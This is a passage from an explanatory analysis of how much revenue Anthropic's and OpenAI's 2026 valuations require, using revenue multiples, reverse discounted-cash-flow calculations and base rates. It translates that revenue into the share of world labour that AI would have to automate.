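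The October estimate comes from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and the December range comes from investors' projections in Buntz. The last full year's revenue is nearly useless for a company growing this fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's audited revenue for 2025 as $4.585 billion, but the company's run rate was already $9 billion at the end of that year, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Futurum Group, 2026).

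A run rate has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that customers will keep buying as they did last month. That is safer to assume for subscription software, whose customers commonly sign for a year or more, than for AI. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, and Sacra puts these usage-based payments at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about eleven weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace.

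So far most customers have stayed and spent much more. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier, including any who left, were together spending nine times as much. But the five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue and could move some of their work to another lab. OpenAI's revenue is at risk for a different reason, as Rolfes estimates that 41% of its subscribers leave within a year.

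### Sales through cloud companies

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. The first method is called *gross* accounting and the second *net* accounting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes both as legitimate. The choice depends largely on whether the lab or the cloud company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the service.

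Two labs with identical businesses can have different revenue multiples if one uses gross accounting and the other uses net. Suppose each lab's customers pay $100 through a cloud company, which takes $20. The lab that uses gross accounting reports $100 of revenue and the one that uses net accounting reports $80, although each keeps $80. If investors value each lab at $2,000, the first has a multiple of 20 and the second a multiple of 25.

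Rolfes argued in July that this explained most of the gap between Anthropic's multiple of 20.5 and OpenAI's multiple of 34, which was based on a slightly higher revenue figure than the one used above. Rolfes assumed that net accounting would remove 30% of Anthropic's revenue, which would raise its multiple to 29. But a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that the reduction would be only 6% to 10%, which would raise the multiple to 22 or 23 and leave most of the gap.

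The Axios estimate deserves more weight because it draws on knowledge of the company's accounts, while Rolfes's 30% is an illustration. But Axios's unnamed source may have had an interest in making the effect look small. If net accounting cut revenue by 10%, Anthropic's multiple at listing would rise from 22 to about 24.5, which hardly affects the comparison with software companies.

### Computing costs

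A dollar of AI revenue usually leaves less for shareholders than a dollar of software revenue. Once a software company has written a program, serving another customer costs it little, so its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivery, is typically 75% or more. An AI lab needs chips and electricity for every answer. Rolfes puts OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 at 33%, with the other 67% of revenue spent on computing. OpenAI had aimed for a margin of 46%.

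Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Sacra cautions that this figure does not give a gross margin, because it includes computing for purposes other than serving customers, such as training new models. A software company would count the equivalent spending as research. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Buntz, estimated in May that Anthropic kept more than 70% of revenue after paying to run its models for customers.

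Dividing the revenue multiple by the share of revenue left gives a fairer comparison:

| Company | Revenue multiple | Share left after computing or delivery costs | Multiple of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical listed software company | 7 | 75% | 9 |
| Anthropic at listing, cost of serving customers only | 22 | 70% | 32 |
| Anthropic at listing, all computing | 22 | 42% | 53 |
| OpenAI in March 2026, using its 2025 margin | 35.5 | 33% | 108 |

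Per dollar of revenue, Anthropic's valuation was about three times that of an ordinary software company. Per dollar left after computing costs, it was between three and six times as high, and OpenAI's was about twelve times as high. This strengthens the case that something exceptional would have to happen to justify these valuations, because a lab that keeps half as much of each dollar of revenue as a software company must eventually sell twice as much to justify the same valuation.

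Investors may expect margins to improve, and there is some evidence for this. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss was more than $8 billion in 2025, but only $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, on seven times the revenue.

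The improvement has not been steady. Computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, which Anthropic attributed to expensive capacity bought on short contracts. Nolan adds that contract discounts and lower prices for new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If competition keeps forcing prices down, customers will get most of the benefit of cheaper computing.

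Anthropic also has to pay for much of its future computing whether or not customers want it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts in the original filing, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. If third-quarter revenue had been a fifth lower and costs the same, the operating loss would have been about $4 billion instead of $0.6 billion. This risk normally lowers a multiple, so investors who paid 22 times revenue must expect strong growth, much better margins or both.

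### Labs with no revenue

Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, so current sales explain none of its $32 billion valuation, and Rolfes lists its multiple as infinity. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 and said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Rolfes also lists xAI, Elon Musk's lab, at 78 times revenue, but that valuation comes from the terms of its merger with SpaceX, another company Musk controlled, not from a sale of shares to outsiders.

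Safe Superintelligence's only planned product is a machine that could presumably do most human work, so its investors very probably give such a machine some chance of existing. That makes the company's valuation look like the best evidence for the automation reading, but we can infer little from it about how large they think that chance is. If failure would make the company worthless, a $32 billion valuation implies a 3.2% chance of a success worth $1 trillion in today's money, or a 0.6% chance of one worth $5 trillion. Investors routinely buy shares in drug companies with no sales on the same reasoning, knowing that most experimental drugs fail.

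Shareholders could also make money even if no one builds superintelligence. CNBC reported in 2025 that Meta had tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and Meta then hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross. A larger company might pay tens of billions of dollars for a team of leading researchers. If investors thought there was a 50% chance of a sale at $60 billion, that alone would account for $30 billion of the valuation.

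Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion at the $32 billion valuation, around 6% of the company, so a small number of enthusiasts could supply the money without many other investors agreeing on the price. The hopes of a few backers of a lab without a product are therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's shareholders expect.

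## Work out the future revenue the price requires

A *reverse valuation* starts from a company's price and solves for the future revenue or profit needed to justify it, whereas a revenue multiple compares the price with current sales. The Larkfield example assumed a revenue and calculated a value from it. To justify its $120 million price, Larkfield needs about $290 million of revenue in ten years, twice what the example assumed. A reverse valuation doesn't require a revenue forecast, but you still have to choose a profit margin, a discount rate and a growth rate for the distant future.

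### One case by hand

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. Suppose its shareholders require a return of 15% a year and receive nothing for ten years. After that, the company turns 25% of its revenue into free cash flow, which grows by 2% a year for ever.

1. At 15% a year, money grows 4.05-fold in ten years (1.15¹⁰). OpenAI must therefore be worth $852 billion × 4.05, or about $3.45 trillion, at the end of year ten.
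2. A buyer who requires 15% from cash that grows by 2% a year will pay next year's cash divided by 0.13. To be worth $3.45 trillion, OpenAI must produce 0.13 × $3.45 trillion, or $448 billion, in year eleven.
3. Year ten's cash is slightly lower, at $448 billion / 1.02, or $439 billion.
4. With a margin of 25%, that takes $439 billion / 0.25, or about $1.76 trillion of revenue.

With *P* as the price, *r* as the discount rate, *g* as growth after year ten and *m* as the free cash flow margin, the required revenue is:

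*P* × (1 + *r*)¹⁰ × (*r* − *g*) / [*m* × (1 + *g*)]

Doubling the price doubles the required revenue, and doubling the margin halves it. The discount rate appears twice, which makes it especially powerful.

### Peterson's calculation

A lab may produce some cash before year ten, and that cash also helps to repay its shareholders. Peterson includes it by adding up ten separate years before the final term:

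λ*P* = Σ [*R*ₜ × *m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ] + *q* × *R*₁₀ × *m*₁₀ × (1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*) × (1 + *r*)¹⁰]

The sign Σ means "add up for every year *t* from 1 to 10". Revenue grows by the same percentage each year, so *R*ₜ = *R*₀ × (*R*₁₀ / *R*₀)^(*t*/10).

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | Announced valuation | $852bn for OpenAI, $965bn for Anthropic |
| λ | Share of that valuation that pays for the business itself | 1 |
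| *R*₀ | Annual revenue at the start | $24bn for OpenAI, $47bn for Anthropic |
| *R*₁₀ | Annual revenue in year ten | The unknown |
| *m*ₜ | Free cash flow margin in year *t* | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% |
| *r* | Discount rate | 15% |
| *g* | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| *q* | Share of the value after year ten that counts | 1 |

The valuations and starting revenues come from the companies, and Peterson chose the other inputs. The factor λ falls below 1 if special share terms inflate the valuation, or if part of the price pays for cash the company already holds. Anthropic, for example, held more than $110 billion of cash before its listing.

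In the main case, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. Their free cash flows that year would be about $330 billion and $367 billion. OpenAI's revenue must grow by 49% a year for ten years, and Anthropic's by 41%. The hand calculation gave a higher figure for OpenAI, $1.76 trillion, because it ignored the cash that arrives during the first ten years.

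Peterson then changes the assumptions:

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case: 15% discount rate, 25% margin | $1.32tn | $1.47tn | $2.79tn |
| Margin reaches 40% | $0.80tn | $0.88tn | $1.68tn |
| Discount rate is 10% | $0.57tn | $0.64tn | $1.21tn |
| 10% discount rate and 40% margin | $0.35tn | $0.39tn | $0.73tn |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1.44tn | $1.63tn | $3.07tn |
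| Business is worth three quarters of the valuation | $0.98tn | $1.09tn | $2.07tn |
| Only half of the value after year ten counts | $2.17tn | $2.39tn | $4.56tn |

The two most quoted totals, $2.79 trillion and $733 billion, differ almost fourfold, although both are based on the same prices. The revenue that the labs' valuations "require" therefore depends mostly on the discount rate and margin the analyst chooses.

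Early losses change the required revenue less than moving the discount rate between 10% and 15% does. The *Financial Times* reported in September that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. When Peterson spreads a loss of that size over the first five years, OpenAI's required revenue rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

### Value after year ten

In Peterson's main case, about three quarters of each lab's value comes from cash it produces after year ten. OpenAI's $852 billion breaks down roughly as follows:

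| Period | Contribution to today's value |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | $6bn |
| Years 6 to 10 | $205bn |
| Years 11 to 20 | $447bn |
| After year 20 | $193bn |

The first five years add almost nothing to the valuation because revenue is small and the margin only turns positive in year three. By year ten, revenue is 55 times its starting level and the margin is at its highest, so cash from the 2040s, even heavily discounted, is worth more than anything the company earns this decade.

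For the same reason, starting revenue hardly affects the result. Peterson finds that doubling starting revenue lowers the revenue required in year ten by only 2–3%. The labs' rapid growth in 2026 has therefore brought them closer to that requirement without reducing it much.

A buyer at these prices relies on the lab to keep its customers and its margin long after its fast growth ends. In Peterson's main case, cash flow grows by 2% a year indefinitely after year ten. If the lab loses its business to a rival or a free model in year eleven, shareholders lose most of what they paid for, however fast the company grew before then. Halving the value of the cash flow after year ten raises the required revenue by about 63%.

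### The choice of discount rate

Cutting the discount rate from 15% to 10% lowers OpenAI's required revenue by 57%, while raising the margin from 25% to 40% lowers it by 40%. The discount rate has the larger effect because it changes both the return shareholders need and the price a buyer will pay at the end of year ten. Shareholders need four times their money after ten years at 15%, but only 2.6 times at 10%. The buyer will pay about 8 times the company's cash flow at 15% and about 13 times at 10%.

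The right rate depends partly on what it represents. Investors in young private companies often use a high rate to allow for the chance of failure. A 15% rate gives the same answer as a 10% rate combined with a 4.3% chance each year that the company becomes worthless. If the rate includes this risk, Peterson's $1.32 trillion is the revenue OpenAI needs in the futures where it survives, rather than the average across all possible futures.

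Estimates for Anthropic as a listed company use lower rates. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, used 10% in August and 9.74% in October. A rate near 10% is a better guide to Anthropic's current price than 15%, because its shareholders can now sell at any time and the company has tens of billions of dollars of revenue. A higher rate is easier to defend for OpenAI, which is still private and is losing far more cash.

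The range of margins is harder to narrow. Peterson compares two established companies, ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription, and the consulting firm Accenture. ServiceNow turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment, and Accenture turned 15.6%. Subtracting the value of the shares they gave to staff, a real cost to other shareholders, lowers the figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. A lab might come to resemble ServiceNow if it sells access to its models, or Accenture if it does whole projects for customers. A 40% margin would be higher than either company's, although the chip designer Nvidia earns more than that.

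### Different revenues, similar profits

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (August 2026), Damodaran calculated how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify a rumoured $2 trillion valuation. He assumed an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a discount rate of 10%. The company would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matures in ten years. If that takes 15 years, it would need close to $2 trillion, because shareholders who require a 10% annual return need 61% more after waiting another five years.

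Peterson's formula, with Damodaran's margin and discount rate, gives a required revenue of about $1.1 trillion for the same price. The two methods therefore agree closely, and the large differences between published estimates come mostly from their inputs.

In October, New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, calculated a much higher figure: Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to be worth $2 trillion. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the firm assumed a margin of only 10%, which Anthropic would reach at once and keep for a decade. At the low end, Chan Ahn calculated in an analysis carried by the online broker Webull that $725 billion in 2036 would be enough at a 10% discount rate, or $950 billion at 13%.

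| Calculation for Anthropic at $2tn | Required revenue | Yearly profit or free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Peterson, 15% rate and 25% margin | $3.12tn | $780bn |
| New Constructs, in Dina, 10% margin | $3.6tn | $358bn |
| Damodaran, August, 10% rate and 30% margin | $1.2tn | $360bn |
| Peterson, 10% rate and 40% margin | $0.82tn | $328bn |
| Ahn, in Webull, 10% rate and 25% margin | $0.73tn | $181bn |

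New Constructs, a very bearish firm, and Damodaran, a fairly neutral professor, both think that a $2 trillion Anthropic must make about $360 billion a year in profit by the mid-2030s. Their estimates of the revenue needed to produce that profit differ by a factor of three. This difference matters a great deal for the claim about automation, because customers' spending is a better guide than the lab's profit to how much work AI is doing.

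Ahn's requirement is half as large because Ahn assumes buyers in 2036 will pay 25 times free cash flow, compared with about 13 times in Peterson's formula at a 10% discount rate. The lower multiple seems safer. People pay 25 times for companies they expect to keep growing quickly, and a company with $725 billion of sales has less room to grow.

### Damodaran's forward valuation

In October Damodaran estimated Anthropic's value from a forecast of its business. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), gives the main figures. Damodaran thought it reasonable for revenue to approach $1 trillion in 2036. He assumed an operating margin of 27.5% and one dollar of investment for every three dollars of added sales, and valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. Three weeks later the company priced its listing at almost exactly that value.

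Damodaran's two calculations are roughly consistent. Scaling the August revenue requirement down in proportion to the price gives about $890 billion for a $1.48 trillion company, which is close to the October forecast.

Damodaran's forecast for Anthropic's 2036 revenue ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best. With revenue of $200 billion, Anthropic would probably be worth only a few hundred billion dollars. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) also warns that spending on AI agents may be cyclical and that Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing put it at risk of default. Its BB+ credit rating is just below the level lenders regard as safe.

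This valuation shows that someone could pay the listing price based on a single central forecast, without adding a small chance of an enormous payoff. That removes one argument for thinking investors expect most labour to be automated, which is that no ordinary forecast can justify such prices. It doesn't settle whether $1 trillion of revenue is an ordinary forecast.

### The $144 billion estimate

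New Constructs also valued Anthropic at as little as $144 billion, a tenth of the listing price. In that scenario, Anthropic's margin improves to 20% over ten years and its growth slows to 20% a year from 2028. It would make $89 billion of after-tax profit in 2035, about what Meta made in the past year. At a 20% margin, that profit implies revenue of roughly $445 billion, more than Peterson's most favourable case requires for a valuation of $965 billion.

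The low value of $144 billion must therefore come largely from losses and heavy investment along the way. New Constructs put Anthropic's 2025 operating margin at minus 175%, and if the improvement starts from there, the scenario includes several years of very large losses. Fast growth can destroy value when each sale loses money, but Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was only about 4% of revenue, which makes $144 billion a poor estimate. New Constructs' middle case, with growth of 36% a year from 2028, gives $1.1 trillion, which is within the range of other estimates.

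Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, have a similar doubt for a different reason. They accept that revenue has grown explosively and that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, but think its spending commitments make a $2 trillion valuation very hard to justify. Many of those commitments are for computing, which would lower the margin in the formula.

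### Phalippou's objection

Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, thinks such calculations are largely meaningless. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can forecast them for an industry whose technological leader can change within months. Discounting cash flows may work for an electricity utility, but for Anthropic, small changes in a growth rate decades away can produce whatever answer the analyst wants.

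The post's title continues "My Valuation Is Under $1 Billion", a figure that makes more sense as a criticism of trillion-dollar valuations than as a competing estimate. Phalippou gives no calculation for it and says there is no cash-flow model to show. The post also concedes that Anthropic might reach the profits needed to justify $1.4 trillion, or substantially exceed them. Someone who gave that outcome even a 1% chance, and expected the company to be worth nothing otherwise, would value it at $14 billion. It would therefore be wrong to average Phalippou's figure with Damodaran's $1.48 trillion.

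Phalippou roughly calculates that a $1.4 trillion company valued at 25 times earnings needs about $56 billion of yearly profit, which at a 20% margin requires $280 billion of revenue. This is far below the other estimates because it leaves out the return investors require while they wait for revenue to grow. If Anthropic took ten years to reach $280 billion and investors then valued it at $1.4 trillion, a buyer at that price would have earned no return. For the buyer to earn 10% a year over those ten years, with the same multiple and margin, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach about $725 billion.

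The objection is serious, and the record of forecasts supports it. *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030* (Newcomer, 2026) published slides that the investment firm Coatue showed prospective investors in January. Coatue expected Anthropic to have $18 billion of revenue in 2026 and a run rate of $30 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, and its run rate was roughly $80 billion by the end of October. A forecast for 2036 deserves little trust if a specialist investor can be wrong by more than half about the next ten months.

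Phalippou also asks what would stop rivals from taking the profits. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI all scored about 1,500 on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers, and were within 22 points of one another. This is probably the most damaging part of the criticism, because three quarters of the value in Peterson's main case comes from the years after year ten.

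This objection counts more against Damodaran's October valuation than against the reverse calculations. A reverse valuation works out what would have to happen to justify the price, such as Anthropic earning $1 trillion, without predicting that it will. Readers can then judge how likely that is. But Phalippou is right that even this requires assumptions about margins and competition for decades ahead.

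### Required revenue at the latest prices

Peterson's main figures use prices from March and May, which are now out of date. Putting more recent prices and revenues into the same formula gives:

| Price | Starting revenue | Needed in year ten at 15% and a 25% margin | Needed in year ten at 10% and a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $1.25tn sought | $50bn | $1.92tn | $0.50tn |
| Anthropic, $1.5tn at listing | $68bn | $2.29tn | $0.60tn |
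| Anthropic, $2.2tn on 4 December | $68bn | $3.40tn | $0.89tn |

Anthropic's valuation rose from its listing price to about $2.2 trillion in just over two weeks. That rise increased the yearly revenue it would need to justify its price by between $290 billion and $1.1 trillion.

The revenue required in the third column is very high. OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $4.2 trillion a year at the first two prices, or $5.3 trillion with Anthropic at its December price. The totals in the last column are much lower, at $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

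### Comparison with the largest companies

Walmart and Amazon, the largest companies in the world by sales, each take in a little over $700 billion a year. Peterson's most favourable total of $733 billion would give the two labs together about as much revenue as either company. In the main case, the labs would need $2.79 trillion, slightly more than the combined revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle over the past year, which New Constructs puts at about $2.6 trillion.

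All these amounts are in mid-2030s dollars, so inflation makes the target a little easier to reach. If inflation averages 2.5%, $2.79 trillion in ten years will be worth about $2.2 trillion in today's dollars.

Profits are a stricter test than sales, since Walmart keeps only a few cents of each dollar of sales. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion and had earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year. Its profits have since grown, and New Constructs puts them at $184 billion after tax for the latest twelve months. To justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have to earn about twice that a year by the mid-2030s. This would be a record, but Nvidia already makes profits of the same order of magnitude without doing most of the world's work. However, Nvidia's profits come largely from the AI boom, so they could shrink if the labs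 disappoint.

### Historical rates of growth

Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who study investment at Morgan Stanley, use *base rates*, which measure how often similar companies have achieved something in the past. In *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), they compared OpenAI's own forecasts with the sales growth of American public companies from 1950 to 2024.

OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from about $13 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, which is growth of 72.7% a year. No company had grown that fast in any of almost 3,700 five-year periods that began with sales of $10–15 billion, or in any of more than 16,400 that began with sales of at least $6.5 billion. Companies that started with sales of $8–12 billion grew by an average of 5.7% a year.

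An event with no precedent can still happen. One rule of thumb estimates the upper limit of its chance by dividing three by the number of past cases, which gives less than 0.1% here. But the cases are not independent, because the same company can appear many times with different starting years. A similar sample of smaller companies covered nearly 18,900 periods but only 2,229 different firms. The true chance could be well above the rule's answer, especially when a new technology appears.

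Since the data ended, Nvidia has come close to setting a precedent. Its revenue grew by an average of 67% a year, from $16.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2021 to $215.9 billion five years later.

Mauboussin and Callahan treat base rates as a starting point that new evidence should change. As reasons to rate OpenAI's chances higher, they mention that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months and that the company's sales grew by about 250% in 2025. Their follow-up, Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), adds that past results don't prove the forecast unachievable. But many disruptive technologies appeared after 1950 without producing such growth, and most of the fastest-growing companies grew by buying other firms.

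Revenue growth since then has been strong. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that the two labs' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion by the end of September, so it now needs to grow by about 45% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030. That is still exceptional, but much less so than 72.7%.

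Peterson's main case looks weakest in requiring ten years of fast growth, which is harder to achieve than five. At the listing price, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 42% a year for a decade. Facebook's grew by 41% a year in the ten years after 2011, but from a far smaller base. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, 24% a year is enough. Amazon's revenue grew by about 20% a year between 2018 and 2023, from $233 billion to $575 billion, so a very large company can grow at a rate not far below 24%, at least for five years.

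### The 2028 forecast

Anthropic's revenue can be checked sooner against the company's own forecast, which is $190–200 billion for 2028, according to two people familiar with its finances quoted in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). Bankers and investors were using forecasts like this one to price the shares, so the company had a reason to make it attractive.

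Even so, it looks cautious compared with recent growth. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, annual revenue will reach about $230 billion in 2028. The table extends this linear trend and compares it with others' forecasts and calculations.

| Year | Revenue if each quarter adds $5.4bn | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $230bn | Anthropic's forecast: $190bn–$200bn |
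| 2030 | $400bn | Needed for a $965bn valuation, according to PitchBook (2026): $345bn–$450bn |
| 2036 | $920bn | Damodaran's October forecast: near $1tn |

On this straight-line path, yearly growth would fall to about 10% by the mid-2030s, but Anthropic would still come close to the revenue on which Damodaran based a value of $1.48 trillion. So if a 10% discount rate is right and margins become as good as Damodaran assumes, the listing price doesn't require growth to stay exponential for a decade. With a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, the same path would reach only about 40% of the $2.29 trillion in revenue required.

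Adding $5.4 billion every quarter for ten years is a strong assumption. The first few quarters matter a lot because later growth builds on them. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate the return to someone who buys at $2 trillion, assuming that after one more year Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade from a similar size. If the coming year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the return of about 5% on US government bonds. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9% a year.

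The lower figure seems too low, since it is barely above October's run rate and would mean that growth had almost stopped. The higher one would mean Anthropic reached its 2028 forecast a year early. The straight line gives about $144 billion for 2027, roughly midway between the two. Anthropic's results over the next four quarters will therefore be better evidence of whether a $2 trillion price is reasonable than any assumption about the 2040s, even though most of the value comes from that decade.

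## Convert the required revenue into an amount of automated work

People earned about $62 trillion from their work in 2025, more than twenty times the $2.79 trillion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together need in Peterson's main case. If the labs charged what the workers they replaced had earned, and kept all the money, they could reach that revenue by automating less than 3% of the world's work in 2036. But AI work will probably cost much less than human work, and other companies will take some of what customers pay, so the same revenue could represent ten times as much work or more.

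### World labour income

The $62 trillion is world output multiplied by the share of it that goes to workers. World output was $118.35 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* puts labour's share at 52.6%, down from 53.0% in 2015.

That share comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. It includes wages, benefits, employers' social contributions and the labour income of self-employed people, according to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026). The ILO uses models to estimate the share, and its estimates change slightly between editions. Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* reported an earlier ILO figure of 52.3%. The difference is worth about $350 billion a year, which is small relative to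 world labour income but about three times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Labour income at market exchange rates is probably slightly above $62 trillion. The UN expresses the fall in labour's share in purchasing-power dollars, which suggests that its world average gives poorer countries more weight than market rates would. Workers in rich countries usually receive a larger share of output, so giving those countries more weight would raise the average.

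If labour income grows by 5% a year from 2025, it will reach $106 trillion in 2036. World output in dollars grew by 4.6% a year between 2021 and 2025, and at nearly the same rate over the ten years from 2015, when it was $74.9 trillion according to DBnomics' *World*. The 5% assumption also fits the International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% real growth in 2026, reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), if inflation adds about two points. But growth in dollars is uneven. World output was no higher in 2015 than in 2012, largely because the dollar had strengthened, while the IMF forecast in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) implies a rise of about 8% in 2026 alone.

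If total pay grows by 3% to 6% a year, it will reach $86 trillion to $118 trillion in 2036, and $100 trillion is a round figure within that range. The projection deliberately leaves out the effects of automation because it estimates what people would earn if they still did all the work themselves. If machines take over half of all work, actual pay in 2036 could be far below $100 trillion, or above it if the remaining workers become much more productive.

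### From revenue to labour

Suppose a customer of Larkfield, the invented invoice-software company, used to pay a clerk $60,000 a year. The customer now pays Larkfield $12,000 a year for a program that does all the clerk's work. The program runs on a lab's model, and Larkfield pays the lab $6,000 of that. Each dollar of the lab's revenue therefore corresponds to ten dollars of the clerk's former pay.

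To apply this to the whole world, let *R* be the labs' revenue and *W* world labour income. Let *f* be the price of AI work as a fraction of the pay it replaces, which is 0.2 for Larkfield's customer, and *s* the share of customers' spending that reaches the labs, which is 0.5. Customers must then spend *R* / *s* on AI work, and people would have earned *R* / (*f* × *s*) for doing the same work. Dividing by *W* gives *a*, the share of labour income automated:

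*a* = *R* / (*W* × *f* × *s*)

In Peterson's main case, *R* is $2.79 trillion. If *s* is 0.5, customers must spend $5.58 trillion a year on AI work. If *f* is 0.2, that buys work that people would have been paid $27.9 trillion to do, or 28% of world labour income. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, Peterson's required revenue falls to $733 billion, and the same steps give 7%.

| Price as a fraction of pay (*f*) | Share reaching the labs (*s*) | Labs' revenue per dollar of pay replaced | Labour automated for $2.79tn | Labour automated for $733bn |
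|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1.00 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 cents | 11% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 cents | 28% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 cents | 56% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 cents | Over 100% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | Half a cent | Over 100% | Over 100% |

The cheaper AI work is, the more human work a given revenue represents. An investor who expects AI to do an accountant's job for a few dollars must expect it to replace a very large number of accountants before the labs earn $2.79 trillion. At a low enough price, even automating all human work would not bring in that much. If the labs receive 2.5 cents for each dollar of pay they replace, full automation would bring in only $2.5 trillion a year.

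The necessity version of the claim, that the labs need most labour to be automated, is therefore true in Peterson's main case only if they receive between 2.8 and 5.6 cents per dollar of pay replaced. If they receive more, they can reach the required revenue by automating less than half of all work, and if they receive less, they can't reach it even by automating all of it. When the required revenue is $733 billion, the range is only 0.7 to 1.5 cents.

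More recent prices shift the range upwards. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking and Anthropic's market price on 4 December, the labs together need $5.3 trillion in revenue, assuming a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin. If they earn 10 cents for each dollar of pay for the work they automate, they would have to automate 53% of labour, just over the threshold for "most". With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the share falls to 14%. The same prices can therefore seem to require automating most labour or a fairly modest share of it, depending on financial assumptions unrelated to AI.

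World labour income affects the result much less than the price of AI work or the financial assumptions do. Using $86 trillion instead of $100 trillion raises the 28% to 32%, and using $118 trillion lowers it to 24%.

A calculation for the whole industry gives a similar answer. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran assumed that all AI product and service companies were together worth $5 trillion and would earn an average margin of 20%, which would require $5 trillion of revenue after ten years. These companies include the intermediaries between the labs and the customer, so *s* is close to 1. If AI work costs a fifth of human pay, the industry would have to automate about 25% of labour.

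### Who receives the spending

Peterson splits *s* into the share of customers' spending that reaches companies selling models and the share of those companies' revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. If each is 70%, about half of the spending reaches the two labs. Rivals such as Google receive part of the rest, so *a* also includes work done by their models.

Cloud companies' fees are a small part of the loss. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue, so these fees reduce its profit but not *R*. Companies like Larkfield, which build a product around someone else's model, could take far more.

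A lab can keep more of the spending by doing the whole job itself. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers install its models, which would bring it closer to doing that. But Peterson points out that such services usually lower a company's margin. A lower margin raises the revenue required, so a higher *s* doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of labour the labs must automate.

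ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that customers will spend $452 billion on AI software in 2026. The main case requires total spending of $5.58 trillion, about twelve times as much.

### The price of AI work

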